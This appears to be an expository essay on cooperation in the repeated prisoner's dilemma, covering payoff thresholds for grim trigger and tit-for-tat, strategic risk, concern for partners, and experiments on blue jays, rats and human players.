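Grim trigger sustains cooperation when 1 − δ is at most (R − P)/(T − P), and it is the safer choice when 1 − δ is below (R − P)/(T − S). The second condition is stricter because the sucker's payoff, S, is lower than P, which makes the denominator larger.

The usual threshold for δ does not depend on S because it assumes the partner is certain to cooperate, and a player with such a partner never receives S. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives the required δ for any probability p that a player assigns to the partner cooperating, and shows that S drops out only when p is exactly 1. He uses this result to model players who can talk before the game. Talking makes each player more confident that the other will cooperate, which lowers the δ they need, but that δ still depends on S as long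 as any doubt remains.

Changing one payoff at a time shows how differently T and S enter. In the next table, the last column assumes δ = 0.75.

| T, R, P, S | Grim-trigger threshold | Extra tit-for-tat threshold | Risk threshold | Break-even belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 5, 3, 1, −5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Lowering T makes cooperation easier by every measure. Lowering S to −5 does not change the grim-trigger threshold, but it triples the probability a player must assign to its partner playing grim trigger before cooperation is worthwhile. At δ = 0.75, always defecting then has the higher expected payoff if the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. Lowering S also makes tit-for-tat a stronger deterrent, because a player who defects once must now accept −5 to win back the partner's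 cooperation. A low S therefore discourages players from starting to cooperate but also discourages those already cooperating from defecting, so an experimenter who lowers S should expect cooperation to fall mainly in the opening rounds.

In an earlier discussion paper, *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Spagnolo and Blonski point out that economists who model cartels and informal contracts usually ignore the payoff a player gets when cheated. They find that every cooperative equilibrium is risk-dominated for a significant range of payoffs and values of δ. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger is a risk-dominated equilibrium when δ is between 0.5 and 0.6.

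A player need not assume even odds, so 0.6 is a benchmark and the break-even belief is the more general measure. But the benchmark has some support from human play. Spagnolo and colleagues report that people followed the stricter threshold when the two predicted different changes in cooperation.

Risk also grows with the number of partners. Vespa and colleagues consider groups in which cooperation succeeds only if everybody cooperates, with T = 29, R = 20, P = 11 and S = 2 dollars and δ = 0.75. With one partner, the break-even belief that the partner will cooperate is one third. With three partners who decide independently, the chance that all three cooperate must reach one third, so the player must believe that each will cooperate with a probability of about 0.69, even though the temptation and the length of the game are unchanged. If the player expects all three to act alike, the required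 belief stays at one third.

Cooperation that appears when δ passes the risk threshold does not identify the strategy behind it. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, shows that the same threshold implies an equilibrium in a strategy called Semi-Grim, which cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection and chooses at random after anything else. Despite the paper's title, a Semi-Grim player is contingent in the sense that matters for a test, because whatever it did last round, it is more likely to cooperate if its partner cooperated. But it would often not retaliate against a single defection, so a test that looked for retaliation after every defection could mistake it for an unconditional cooperator.

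### When the partner's payoff counts

All these thresholds are for given payoffs. Suppose instead that an agent adds w times its partner's payoff to its own, as Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learners did. When both players cooperate or both defect, they get the same payoff, so R becomes R + wR and P becomes P + wP. When only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, so T becomes T + wS and S becomes S + wT. Starting from T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the effective payoffs are as follows.

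| w | T | R | P | S | Effective game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Snowdrift game |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 4 | Harmony game |

The order of S and P changes when 5w exceeds 1 + w, or w > 1/4. The order of R and T changes when 3 + 3w exceeds 5, or w > 2/3. In the first section's example, with T = 4, both changes came at w = 1/3, so the game went straight from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game. Raising T to 5 creates a wide range of w, from 1/4 to 2/3, where the game is neither. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4 (from 1 to 5), so a little concern for the partner is enough to justify it. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, so it takes much more concern to justify.

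An agent in the middle band behaves in ways that neither simple explanation would suggest. With w = 0.5, it does better in a single round to cooperate if it thinks its partner will cooperate with a probability below 2/3, and to defect otherwise. It also has a reason not to retaliate, because when its partner defects, it gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. It may therefore keep cooperating with a partner that exploits it, yet defect against one that reliably cooperates.

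R overtakes T at a weight of (T − R)/(R − S), which is also the extra tit-for-tat threshold. A defection raises the player's payoff by T − R and lowers the partner's by R − S in the same round. A tit-for-tat partner then lowers the player's payoff by R − S in the next round. A concerned agent weighs the partner's loss by w and a forward-looking agent weighs its own later loss by δ, so either w = 0.7 or δ = 0.7 can keep an agent from defecting on a cooperator. An observer who sees only that the agent doesn't defect can't tell which weight is responsible.

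Concern and retaliation can also work together. Suppose that δ = 0.4, below the 0.5 that grim trigger needs, and that both players have w = 0.2, too little to change the order of the payoffs. Neither is enough alone, but this much concern lowers the grim-trigger threshold to (5 − 3.6)/(5 − 1.2), or about 0.37, so cooperation becomes possible. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, find a similar effect among relatives, modeling relatedness as like individuals meeting more often than they would by chance. A little reciprocity can greatly reduce the relatedness that cooperation needs to evolve. They also find that without relatedness, reciprocity may be stable once established but can't invade a population of defectors. In the table of beliefs above, this corresponds to a p close to zero, where grim trigger loses at any δ below 1.

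A negative w describes rivalry, in which an agent counts its partner's loss as a gain. At w = −0.5, the grim-trigger threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.78. Rivals can still cooperate in this case, but only if the game is likely to last much longer.

### The trap in comparing whole strategies

Researchers often can't represent single rounds as a payoff matrix, so they run whole strategies against each other and tabulate the average payoffs. If some strategies retaliate, the table can describe a different game from the one the agents play in each round.

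With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players average 3 per round and two players who always defect average 1, where the average is the total multiplied by 1 − δ. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 afterwards, which averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The tit-for-tat player gets 0 and then 1, which averages 0.9.

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
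|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 0.9 |
| Always defect | 1.4 | 1 |

With the two strategies replacing the two actions in the table, R = 3, T = 1.4, P = 1 and S = 0.9. R exceeds T and P exceeds S, so the table is a stag hunt, although every round of the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The average T is as low as 1.4 only because tit-for-tat retaliated by defecting after the first round. Somebody who saw only the table might wrongly conclude that cooperating was in each agent's immediate interest and that retaliation had nothing to do with it.

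In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) deliberately makes the same move, using a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1 and a 0.6 chance of another round. Grim trigger (his "Trigger") earns a total of 7.5 against itself and 4 against always defect, while always defect earns 7 against grim trigger and 5 against itself. He concludes that the prospect of future rounds has turned the problem of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma into that of cooperation in a stag hunt. Players now need quite a lot of trust, since grim trigger does better in his example only if a player believes the other will choose it with a probability above 2/3.

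Skyrms is right that the choice between strategies is a stag hunt, and he acknowledges that repetition makes it one. But his stag hunt is compatible with Axelrod's account of the trenches. If each round were itself a stag hunt, which is one reading of Gelman's argument, the threat of retaliation would be unnecessary. Calling an apparent prisoner's dilemma a stag hunt therefore means little until we know whether the payoffs come from single rounds or from whole strategies.

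Biologists have calculated how much repetition can change a game. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* recalculates the payoffs under five mechanisms of cooperation, including direct reciprocity. *Dynamic utility* uses the same matrix for direct reciprocity, and its example is equivalent to Skyrms's payoffs with a continuation chance of 0.2. The advantage of defecting shrinks from 1 to 0.6 against a cooperator and from 1 to 0.8 against a defector. Both are still positive, so the strategy-level table remains a prisoner's dilemma. According to Skyrms, this holds whenever the continuation chance is below 0.5.

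In general, the difference T − R becomes (1 − δ)(T − R) − δ(R − P) in the table of averages, and P − S becomes (1 − δ)(P − S). The first expression is negative exactly when δ exceeds the grim-trigger threshold. The second has the same sign as P − S for any δ below 1. Retaliation of this kind can therefore make a prisoner's dilemma look like a stag hunt, but never like a harmony game. If S is above P in a table for such strategies, it must also be above P in the single round.

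A researcher who knows δ and knows that retaliation starts after one round can recover the single-round payoffs from the averages. In the table above, T is (1.4 − 0.9 × 1)/0.1 = 5 and S is (0.9 − 0.9 × 1)/0.1 = 0. With trained agents, whose rules may be unknown, it is safer to score single rounds or to compare strategies that don't respond to past moves. Always cooperate and always defect, each played against itself and the other, average exactly 5, 3, 1 and 0.

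A table of this kind can also make an outcome look stable by leaving out a strategy that would upset it. Matches of exactly ten rounds, with every round counting equally, give the same averages of 3, 1.4, 1 and 0.9, so two players using tit-for-tat appear to have no reason to switch. But a player who knows the length can cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns a total of 32 against tit-for-tat, compared with 30 for cooperating to the end.

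### Predictions that separate the explanations

An experimenter can test why two agents cooperate by changing the game in several ways. The next table lists how each change should affect agents that learn which actions earn higher payoffs, provided the change preserves the order of the stage-game payoffs. The columns refer to effective payoffs, which include any concern for the partner.

| Change | Prisoner's dilemma with retaliation | Stag hunt | Harmony game |
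|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the future | Cooperation ends | Cooperation can last if each expects it of the other | Cooperation lasts |
| Raise T | Cooperation needs a higher δ | Cooperation needs more trust | No effect |
| Lower S | Cooperation needs more trust | Cooperation needs more trust | No effect |
| Partner always cooperates | Agent learns to defect | Agent cooperates | Agent cooperates |
| Partner always defects | Agent learns to defect | Agent learns to defect | Agent cooperates |

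Some learning rules don't lead to the better-paying action. In *Exploring the cooperative regimes in a model of agents without memory*, Fort simulated 1,000 agents who met at random and remembered nothing about each other. After each encounter, an agent compared its payoff with an expected payoff estimated from its own rate of cooperation. It then cooperated more often if it had done at least that well, and less often if it hadn't. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agents settled at cooperating about half the time. With R = 5, S = 3, P = 1 and T = 0, a harmony game ordering, they cooperated only 11% of the time.

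Fort's rule explains both results. In the prisoner's dilemma, it made agents cooperate more after meeting a cooperator and less after meeting a defector, so they treated strangers as others had treated them. In the harmony game, an agent that defected always fell short of its estimate, and the rule then made it defect even more. Fort admits that the rule is "quite arbitrary", and few designers would choose it. The simulation still shows that an experimenter should check how an agent learns before inferring its payoffs from its behavior.

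The most direct test is to give agents a new partner every round, with no reputation carried over. This makes δ effectively zero, so retaliation can no longer sustain cooperation. Agents need time to learn this, because habits from the longer game may persist for a while. If they still cooperate after long retraining, that suggests the payoffs of the single round are the cause.

Announcing a last round is a weaker version of the test. By the usual reasoning, players defect in the last round because nothing follows it, then in the round before because cooperation will end anyway, and so on back to the start. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) studies players who follow grim trigger with a single probability that applies throughout the game. Such a player can't become less reliable in the last round without also becoming less reliable in earlier rounds, where a defection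 brings a long punishment. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this keeps full cooperation stable in any game of three rounds or more. An agent that can't tell the last round from the others might behave the same way, and its cooperation would then survive an announced ending even though it depended on retaliation.

Changing T tests whether there is any greed for reciprocity to restrain. At δ = 0.75, two tit-for-tat players can sustain cooperation when T is 5, but when T is 5.5 the extra threshold rises to 0.83 and each would gain by defecting now and then. In the harmony game above, raising T from 3 to 3.5 gives an agent no reason to change, because R is still 4. In the stag hunt with R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, the same increase raises the break-even belief from 1/2 to 2/3. A fall in cooperation after a rise in T therefore rules out a harmony game but doesn't establish a prisoner's dilemma.

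Changing S has the same limitation, because a lower S makes cooperation riskier in both a stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Changing S is more useful for distinguishing two accounts of repeated play. If agents respond only to whether grim trigger can sustain cooperation, S should make no difference. If they respond to strategic risk, cooperation should fall as S falls, and fall most among agents who are still unsure what the others will do.

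Separating the effects of T and S requires varying them independently. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set R to 1 and P to 0 and treat T − R and P − S as two parameters. They then change both together by the same amount, so their runs can't be used to tell which of the two their agents responded to. They also describe the game as "stag-hunt-like" when P − S is the larger, but it is still a prisoner's dilemma as long as both differences are positive.

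Pairing an agent with an unresponsive partner removes retaliation without shortening the game. If the partner always cooperates, an agent that learns from its payoffs will come to defect if T exceeds R and keep cooperating if R exceeds T. If the partner always defects, the agent will come to cooperate only if S exceeds P. The agent's behavior with both partners therefore shows which of the four games it is effectively playing.

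This works only if the agent can learn during the test. A fixed tit-for-tat player will always cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, even though it could earn more by defecting. A population that learned to cooperate through retaliation may also have stopped retaliating before it is tested. Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, discuss conflicting claims about whether strategies such as tit-for-tat are evolutionarily stable. One difficulty is that an unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players earns as much as they do, so unconditional cooperators can spread by chance. If enough of them do, defectors that would have failed earlier can exploit them. An experimenter who finds no retaliation in such a population should therefore introduce defectors and let learning continue. If the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, defection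 should spread until enough agents retaliate again, whereas in a harmony game the defectors should learn to cooperate.

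## Experiments with fixed payoffs on animals and people

An experimenter who rewards animals with food, or people with money, can set T, R, P and S in advance, then change one of them and see how this affects cooperation. Biologists had watched wild animals take risks together, but they could seldom measure what an animal would have gained by defecting. They turned to experiments to solve this problem, which Axelrod and Gelman had also faced.

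### Disputed payoffs in the field

Small fish sometimes approach a predator, perhaps to judge how dangerous it is, and sometimes they do so in pairs. In 1987 Milinski interpreted an experiment with sticklebacks as tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, report that other biologists dispute this interpretation and that it isn't clear whether the fish were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

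For the game to be a prisoner's dilemma, a fish that hangs back while its partner approaches the predator must do better than one that goes along (T > R), and a fish that approaches alone must do worse than one that stays away with its partner (P > S). But if a pair is safer than a single fish, the one that hangs back may be in more danger than it would be beside its partner, so R exceeds T. If information about the predator is valuable enough, approaching alone may be worth the risk, so S exceeds P. A fish that merely likes company would also turn back when its partner did, and an observer could mistake that for retaliation.

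Territorial defence by lions led to a similar argument. *Do the Iterated Prisoners Dilemma and Tit for Tat help to understand...*, Schluter's reading list on animal cooperation, includes a 1995 study of African lions and a 1996 article titled "Cooperative lions escape the Prisoner's Dilemma". A lion that stays behind when rivals approach avoids injury, which is a reason to think T exceeds R. But if the group is likely to lose its territory without her, staying behind may leave her worse off than fighting.

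Some birds mob predators, harassing them until they leave. Leimar and McNamara say that field experiments on pied flycatchers support reciprocity between neighbours as an explanation, but they also give reasons to consider others. Parents with a nest close to the predator often start the mob, and birds that join later face less danger and are more likely to drive the predator off. Joiners often belong to other species, and keeping track of which of them had helped before would take surprising cognitive ability. Biologists call this kind of cooperation by-product mutualism when each animal's ordinary self-interested behaviour happens to help its neighbours, and in the simplest case the animals are in a harmony game.

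Part of the disagreement is over what "reciprocity" means. Carter (2014), in *The reciprocity controversy*, argues that reciprocity seems rare outside humans mainly because biologists narrowed the term from a broad concept to versions of tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Under the broader meaning, a failure to find exact tit-for-tat is weak evidence against reciprocity. But a broader definition doesn't show that the animals' payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, wrote that after two decades of theory there was still no unambiguous case of stable cooperation among nonhuman animals in a verifiable prisoner's dilemma.

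### Blue jays

In 1995 Clements and Stephens gave pairs of captive blue jays payoffs in food. *The economic basis of cooperation* (Stevens and Stephens, 2004) reports that the jays did not cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but readily cooperated when there was no temptation to cheat. According to Leimar and McNamara, a jay in the second game earned more by cooperating whatever its partner did, which makes it a harmony game.

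The birds could evidently work the apparatus and learn from its payoffs. Their defection in the prisoner's dilemma has at least two possible causes. Jays may care too little about later food for retaliation to deter them, or they may not retaliate, in which case even a patient jay would have no reason to cooperate.

Stephens and colleagues designed their 2002 experiment to separate these causes. In each of eight pairs of jays, one bird was the subject and the other was a "stooge" trained to hop to whichever perch was lit. A computer lit the stooge's perches so that it either played tit-for-tat or always defected. The subject hopped to an inside perch to cooperate or an outside perch to defect, and the birds could see each other only after choosing. The subject's payoffs were T = 6, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0 pellets. The stooge always got two pellets, which kept its hunger roughly constant and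 made it equally willing to go to either perch.

The experimenters also varied when the subject could eat. Plays came in groups of four, five seconds apart, with a wait of almost six minutes between groups. In the immediate treatment, the food arrived after each play. In the accumulated treatment, it dropped into a transparent box, where the subject could see it but not reach it until after the fourth play. A separate test on six jays had shown that the accumulated treatment made them more willing to wait for a larger reward.

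With these payoffs, both grim trigger and tit-for-tat need a δ of at least 0.5 to deter defection. Stephens and colleagues cite studies in which the first second of delay cut the value of food to an animal by as much as half. If jays are that impatient, food five seconds away is worth less than half as much as food now, so δ is below 0.5 even within a group of plays.

Accumulation removes most of this difference, because all the food from a group arrives together. Against a tit-for-tat stooge that begins by cooperating, a bird earns 16 pellets for four cooperative moves. Four defections earn it 12 (6 + 2 + 2 + 2), and only 8 in the next group if it keeps defecting. If we treat the game as a choice between whole groups of plays, it is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperating earns more only because the stooge retaliates.

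Before each test, the subject played a harmony game (R = 4, S = 2, T = 0, P = 0) until it cooperated at least 80% of the time on two consecutive days. The experimenters then switched to the prisoner's dilemma for about 1,000 free choices. Cooperation stayed high only when the stooge played tit-for-tat and the food accumulated. It fell towards zero against a stooge that always defected, whether or not the food accumulated. With tit-for-tat and immediate food, three of the eight birds kept cooperating while the other five drifted towards defection.

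The harmony game is a useful comparison because the stooge was already following its assigned strategy during that phase. Jays facing a constant defector learned to cooperate when S was 2 and P was 0, and stopped when S was 0 and P was 2. The partner behaved identically in both phases, so the change in payoffs must have caused the change in behaviour. Theory predicts this response to a constant defector in each game.

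The stable cooperation with tit-for-tat is harder to interpret. The computer made the stooge retaliate, so the experiment shows that jays can learn to cooperate with a reciprocator, but not whether they would reciprocate themselves. The subjects also started with a strong habit of cooperating. Accumulation might have helped preserve this habit by making it harder to tell which move had earned which pellets. The birds that faced a constant defector did learn to defect under accumulation, but they had more to gain, since four defections earned them 8 pellets and four cooperative moves earned nothing.

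A stooge that always cooperated would have been a better test. Defecting would then have earned 6 pellets a play instead of 4, with no retaliation. Subjects that had cooperated because of retaliation should have learned to defect, while those that had cooperated out of habit might have kept cooperating.

Another check would be to compare the fourth play in each group with the first three, which would show how far ahead the jays were looking. A bird that cares only about the current group does best to cooperate three times and then defect, which earns 18 pellets if the stooge starts by cooperating. The stooge then opens the next group with a defection, so the same plan earns 14. A bird that looks further ahead should cooperate on all four plays and earn 16 in every group.

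### Four sets of payoffs

In the 2004 experiment, Stevens and Stephens let both birds in each of four pairs choose freely. Each bird's choice moved a sliding table that sent pellets to its own cup, its partner's cup or a bin that neither could reach. The experimenters could change the game by putting the pellets in different places. Before each test, the birds played a "cooperate only" game (R = S = 3, T = P = 0) until both cooperated in at least 75% of trials for three days. Each test lasted 1,700 trials. In a fifth of them, the apparatus forced both birds' choices so that they experienced every outcome.

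| Test | T | R | P | S | Mutual cooperation, all trials | Mutual cooperation, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect only | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Opponent control | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

In the "defect only" game, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both pay 2, so even perfectly patient birds would gain nothing by cooperating. The prisoner's dilemma adds one pellet to the value of each cooperative act. In theory this makes cooperation possible when δ is at least 2/3, but the birds behaved much the same in both games. By the last third of each test, mutual cooperation was less common than the 25% expected if each bird had chosen at random.

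Stevens and Stephens conclude that the jays attended to short-term consequences. The result is compatible with the theory of repeated games, because trials were 45 seconds apart and an impatient bird's δ could easily have been below 2/3. The jays' failure to cooperate is therefore weak evidence about what more patient animals would do, but it does count against the view that animals will usually start reciprocating if a prisoner's dilemma is repeated.

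In the "opponent control" game, each bird's choice affects only its partner's food. T equals R and P equals S, so cooperating doesn't change the bird's own food in that round, and neither greed nor fear within the round can explain its choice. Cooperation might then come from reciprocity or concern for the partner, but it might also be left over from the earlier training, since the payoffs don't reward a bird for stopping. Stevens and Stephens mention this effect of training as a possibility. They also suggest that animals avoid choices followed by no food, and note that jays cooperated less in an earlier experiment with a similar game in which the low payoff was 1 instead of 0. Training the birds to defect beforehand would test whether habit is responsible. If it is, they should keep defecting.

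### Reading response probabilities

Stevens and Stephens also calculated how often a jay cooperated after each outcome of the previous trial. The table below compares their figures with those for the two best-known strategies.

| | After R | After S | After T | After P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pavlov | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Jays, defect only | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
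| Jays, prisoner's dilemma | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Jays, opponent control | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

The jays mostly repeated their own last move. In the prisoner's dilemma, a bird that had just cooperated while its partner defected cooperated again 67% of the time, where tit-for-tat and Pavlov would both defect. The partner's last move made a smaller difference. The cooperation rate was higher after the partner had cooperated than after it had defected, by 14 percentage points if the bird itself had cooperated and 11 if it had defected. In the opponent control game, the rate was 5 points higher in the first case and 8 points lower in the second. The jays cooperated most in this game, where these differences show the least sign of reciprocity.

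Stevens and Stephens found, in an analysis of only the last third of the trials, that jays cooperated more often after their partner had cooperated. The birds could also see each other choose, and whichever bird chose second tended to match the first. This matching makes one bird's choice depend on the other's, but it requires no memory of earlier rounds and does not necessarily deter defection.

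The 2002 experiment produced a different pattern, with intermediate rates of cooperation whenever the two birds had made different moves:

| | After R | After S | After T | After P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jays, accumulated food | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Jays, immediate food | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Two unresponsive birds (invented) | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The jays cooperated more after R than after S and more after T than after P, but this does not establish that they responded to their partners. The last row shows the same pattern in the combined records of two imaginary birds that ignore their partners. Both play against tit-for-tat, and one cooperates at random 90% of the time and the other 10%. The first bird contributes nearly all the cases of mutual cooperation and the second nearly all the cases of mutual defection, so combining their records makes it look as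 if the outcome of one round influences the next.

The real jays also differed from each other, with three cooperating and five defecting. Calculating the probabilities for each bird separately would deal with this problem, but a tit-for-tat partner creates another, because its last move copies the subject's move from the round before. A bird that cooperates for a while and then defects for a while will therefore seem to respond to its partner when it is only continuing its own streak. A bird that gradually learns to defect will also seem to be responding to its partner.

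An experimenter can avoid both problems by using forced deviations, in which the partner defects at times that don't depend on the subject's behaviour. If the subject then cooperates less than it does after a randomly chosen cooperative move, the partner's move must have caused the difference.

### Rats that learned to cooperate

Rats have done better than jays in some of these games. Viana, Gordo and colleagues (2010), in *Cognitive and Motivational Requirements for the Emergence of Cooperation*, placed two rats in adjoining mazes, each with one compartment for cooperating and one for defecting. The experimenter put one rat, the stooge, in a compartment, and the other rat then chose. T was 6 pellets and R was 4, while P was one tail pinch and S was three. Each rat played 20 trials a day for ten days. The table gives the average rate of cooperation over the last six days.

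| Condition | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat partner, rats not hungry | 0.58 |
| Partner's moves almost random | 0.20 |
| Tit-for-tat partner, R cut from 4 to 2 pellets | 0.34 |
| Tit-for-tat partner, rats hungry | 0.35 |

Comparing the first two rows gives the best evidence in this experiment that reciprocity mattered. The random partner cooperated in half the trials, and the tit-for-tat partner must have cooperated in a little over half, since it copied the rats. The rats therefore met roughly as much cooperation in both conditions. The main difference was that their choices affected the tit-for-tat partner's next move but not the random partner's.

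As in the jay experiment, the rats did not play tit-for-tat. They cooperated 42% of the time after mutual cooperation and 84% after mutual defection. After a defection, a rat saw the stooge waiting in the defection compartment and could choose between one pinch and three. It usually took the three pinches, which made the stooge cooperate in the next trial. This apparent sacrifice for a later reward may have been small, because when Viana and colleagues offered rats a simple choice between one pinch and three, the rats chose the single pinch only 59% of the time.

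Viana and colleagues suggest that with R = 2, taking turns at defecting yields more than mutual cooperation (2R < T + S), but this is true only if a rat values avoiding a pinch at less than two thirds of a pellet. They count each pinch as a loss of one pellet, so 2R is 4 and T + S is 6 − 3 = 3, and mutual cooperation still yields more. With their values, cutting R raises the grim-trigger threshold from 0.29 to 0.57 and the extra tit-for-tat threshold from 0.29 to 0.8. These increases could explain the drop in cooperation even if taking turns doesn't yield more.

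Hunger reduced cooperation even though the stated payoffs were unchanged. Viana and colleagues had expected this because food deprivation can make rats more impulsive, which would lower δ. Hunger can also make food more valuable, and the two extra pellets for defecting would then matter more relative to the pinches. Hunger may therefore have changed the effective payoffs as well as the rats' patience.

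Delmas, Lew and Zanutto (2019) reached higher cooperation rates with smaller rewards in *High mutual cooperation rates in rats learning reciprocal altruism*. Their rats played against tit-for-tat and earned 1 pellet for mutual cooperation and 2 for defecting against a cooperator. Mutual defection delayed the next trial by 4 seconds, and cooperating with a defector delayed it by 8. Eight of twelve rats learned to cooperate, at an average rate of 86%. When the experimenters swapped the levers for the four best cooperators, all four learned to cooperate again, so a preference for one side can't explain their behaviour.

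These rats cooperated at least 76% of the time after every outcome, and most often (93%) when the partner had just defected. They cooperated almost unconditionally, which is the best strategy against tit-for-tat here. The figures for rare outcomes rest on little evidence, however. Mutual defection made up 4% of trials, or about six of the 150 that each rat contributed to the analysis. Viana and colleagues can show that retaliation was necessary, but Delmas and colleagues can't, because they had no condition with a partner that ignored the rat's choices.

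With T at 3 pellets, three of six new rats learned to cooperate. Raising T to 5 reduced their cooperation from 87% to 61%. The decline rules out a harmony game in which T remains below R, but a larger T also makes it profitable to alternate between defecting and cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, a rat that alternates earns 5 pellets every two trials, compared with 2 for steady cooperation, but incurs one 8-second delay. Defection may therefore have increased because these payoffs do not satisfy the usual condition that 2R exceed T + S.

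### Rats that return help

Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky (2012) tested whether rats reciprocate in *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor*. They trained rats to pull a tray that brought an oat flake to a partner in the next compartment but nothing to the rat that pulled. Each of 14 rats first met a partner that either fed it or did not, and then had seven minutes in which it could feed that partner. The experimenters varied the tray's resistance from 1 newton to 5 newtons, which was about the most a rat could pull.

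If helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the receiver's by b, then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Two rats that can each help the other are in a prisoner's dilemma whenever b > c > 0. Making the tray harder to pull raises c, which increases T − R and P − S by the same amount.

The rats pulled more for partners that had helped them, and less as the resistance increased. The delay before the first pull grew with the resistance only when the partner had refused to help. A visual sign in front of the cage indicated how hard the tray would be to pull, so the rats could hesitate before feeling the resistance. The experiment provides evidence that the rats' help was contingent on their partner's past behavior and sensitive to the effort required. It doesn't establish that b exceeds c for these rats, since the experimenters measured the benefit in oat flakes and the effort in newtons.

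In a second experiment, the rats pulled more for light partners than for heavy ones when the partners were hungry, and more for heavy partners when the partners had eaten. Schneeberger and colleagues suggest that this might reflect empathy. If so, feeding a hungry partner may have been rewarding in itself, which would have offset some of the effort of pulling against the tray's resistance.

*Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* (Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky, 2021) made the memory task harder. Each of 24 rats met four partners on four successive days and could feed one of them on the fifth. Twenty-one gave more food to the partner that had helped them than to the one that had not. The median delay before the first pull was 7 seconds for a past helper and 107 seconds for a past defector. Neither the number of days since the meeting nor the behaviour of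 the most recent partner made a detectable difference, so the rats seem to have remembered individuals.

The experimenters locked the tray so that defectors could not help, which comes close to a forced deviation. But they also chose the keenest pullers from training as cooperators and the least keen as defectors, so a rat might have favoured the cooperators because of how they smelled or behaved, whether or not they had helped. Rats also gave more to the cooperators that had given them more, which is evidence against this explanation. Having the same animals play both roles would show which explanation is right.

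Stephens and his colleagues knew the jays' payoffs in pellets and found little sign that the birds retaliate. Taborsky's group found that rats return help, but had to assume how the payoffs ranked. Leimar and McNamara add that nobody knows how important such helping is for rats in nature.

### People and the chance of another round

Experimenters can tell people the payoffs and the chance of another round, so they don't have to learn them by trial and error. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) used a random draw after each round to decide whether a prisoner's dilemma continued, and compared these games with games that had a fixed number of rounds. This separates the effect of an uncertain future from that of playing more rounds. If the chance of another round (δ) is 0.75, for example, a game lasts four rounds on average, so a game of exactly four rounds is about as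 long but has a known end.

Dal Bó found that the prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour, and that its effect closely followed theoretical predictions. That prospect would have made no difference in a harmony game, so his result is evidence that many participants treated the game as the prisoner's dilemma he designed, and cooperated because of what might happen in later rounds.

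In 2011, Dal Bó and Fréchette reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that where no equilibrium supports cooperation, people cooperate less as they play more games, and cooperation settles at a low level, as it does in single-round experiments. The early cooperation therefore looks like incomplete learning. If concern for the partner had turned the stated payoffs into a harmony game for most participants, they would have kept cooperating.

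Cooperation can still fail when δ is above the grim-trigger threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that it prevailed only under stricter conditions, and not always even when grim trigger was the better choice against a partner equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. Their later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018), combines data from many experiments. Cooperation was more common where an equilibrium could support it, but it reached high levels only where it remained worthwhile despite considerable doubt about whether the partner would cooperate.

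With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, grim trigger can sustain cooperation at δ = 0.55, but a player has to be about 69% sure that the partner is using it too. Northcott and Alexandrova doubt that the prisoner's dilemma predicts much, partly because cooperation varies greatly in experiments. The survey partly answers this objection by showing that some of the variation follows from δ and strategic risk.

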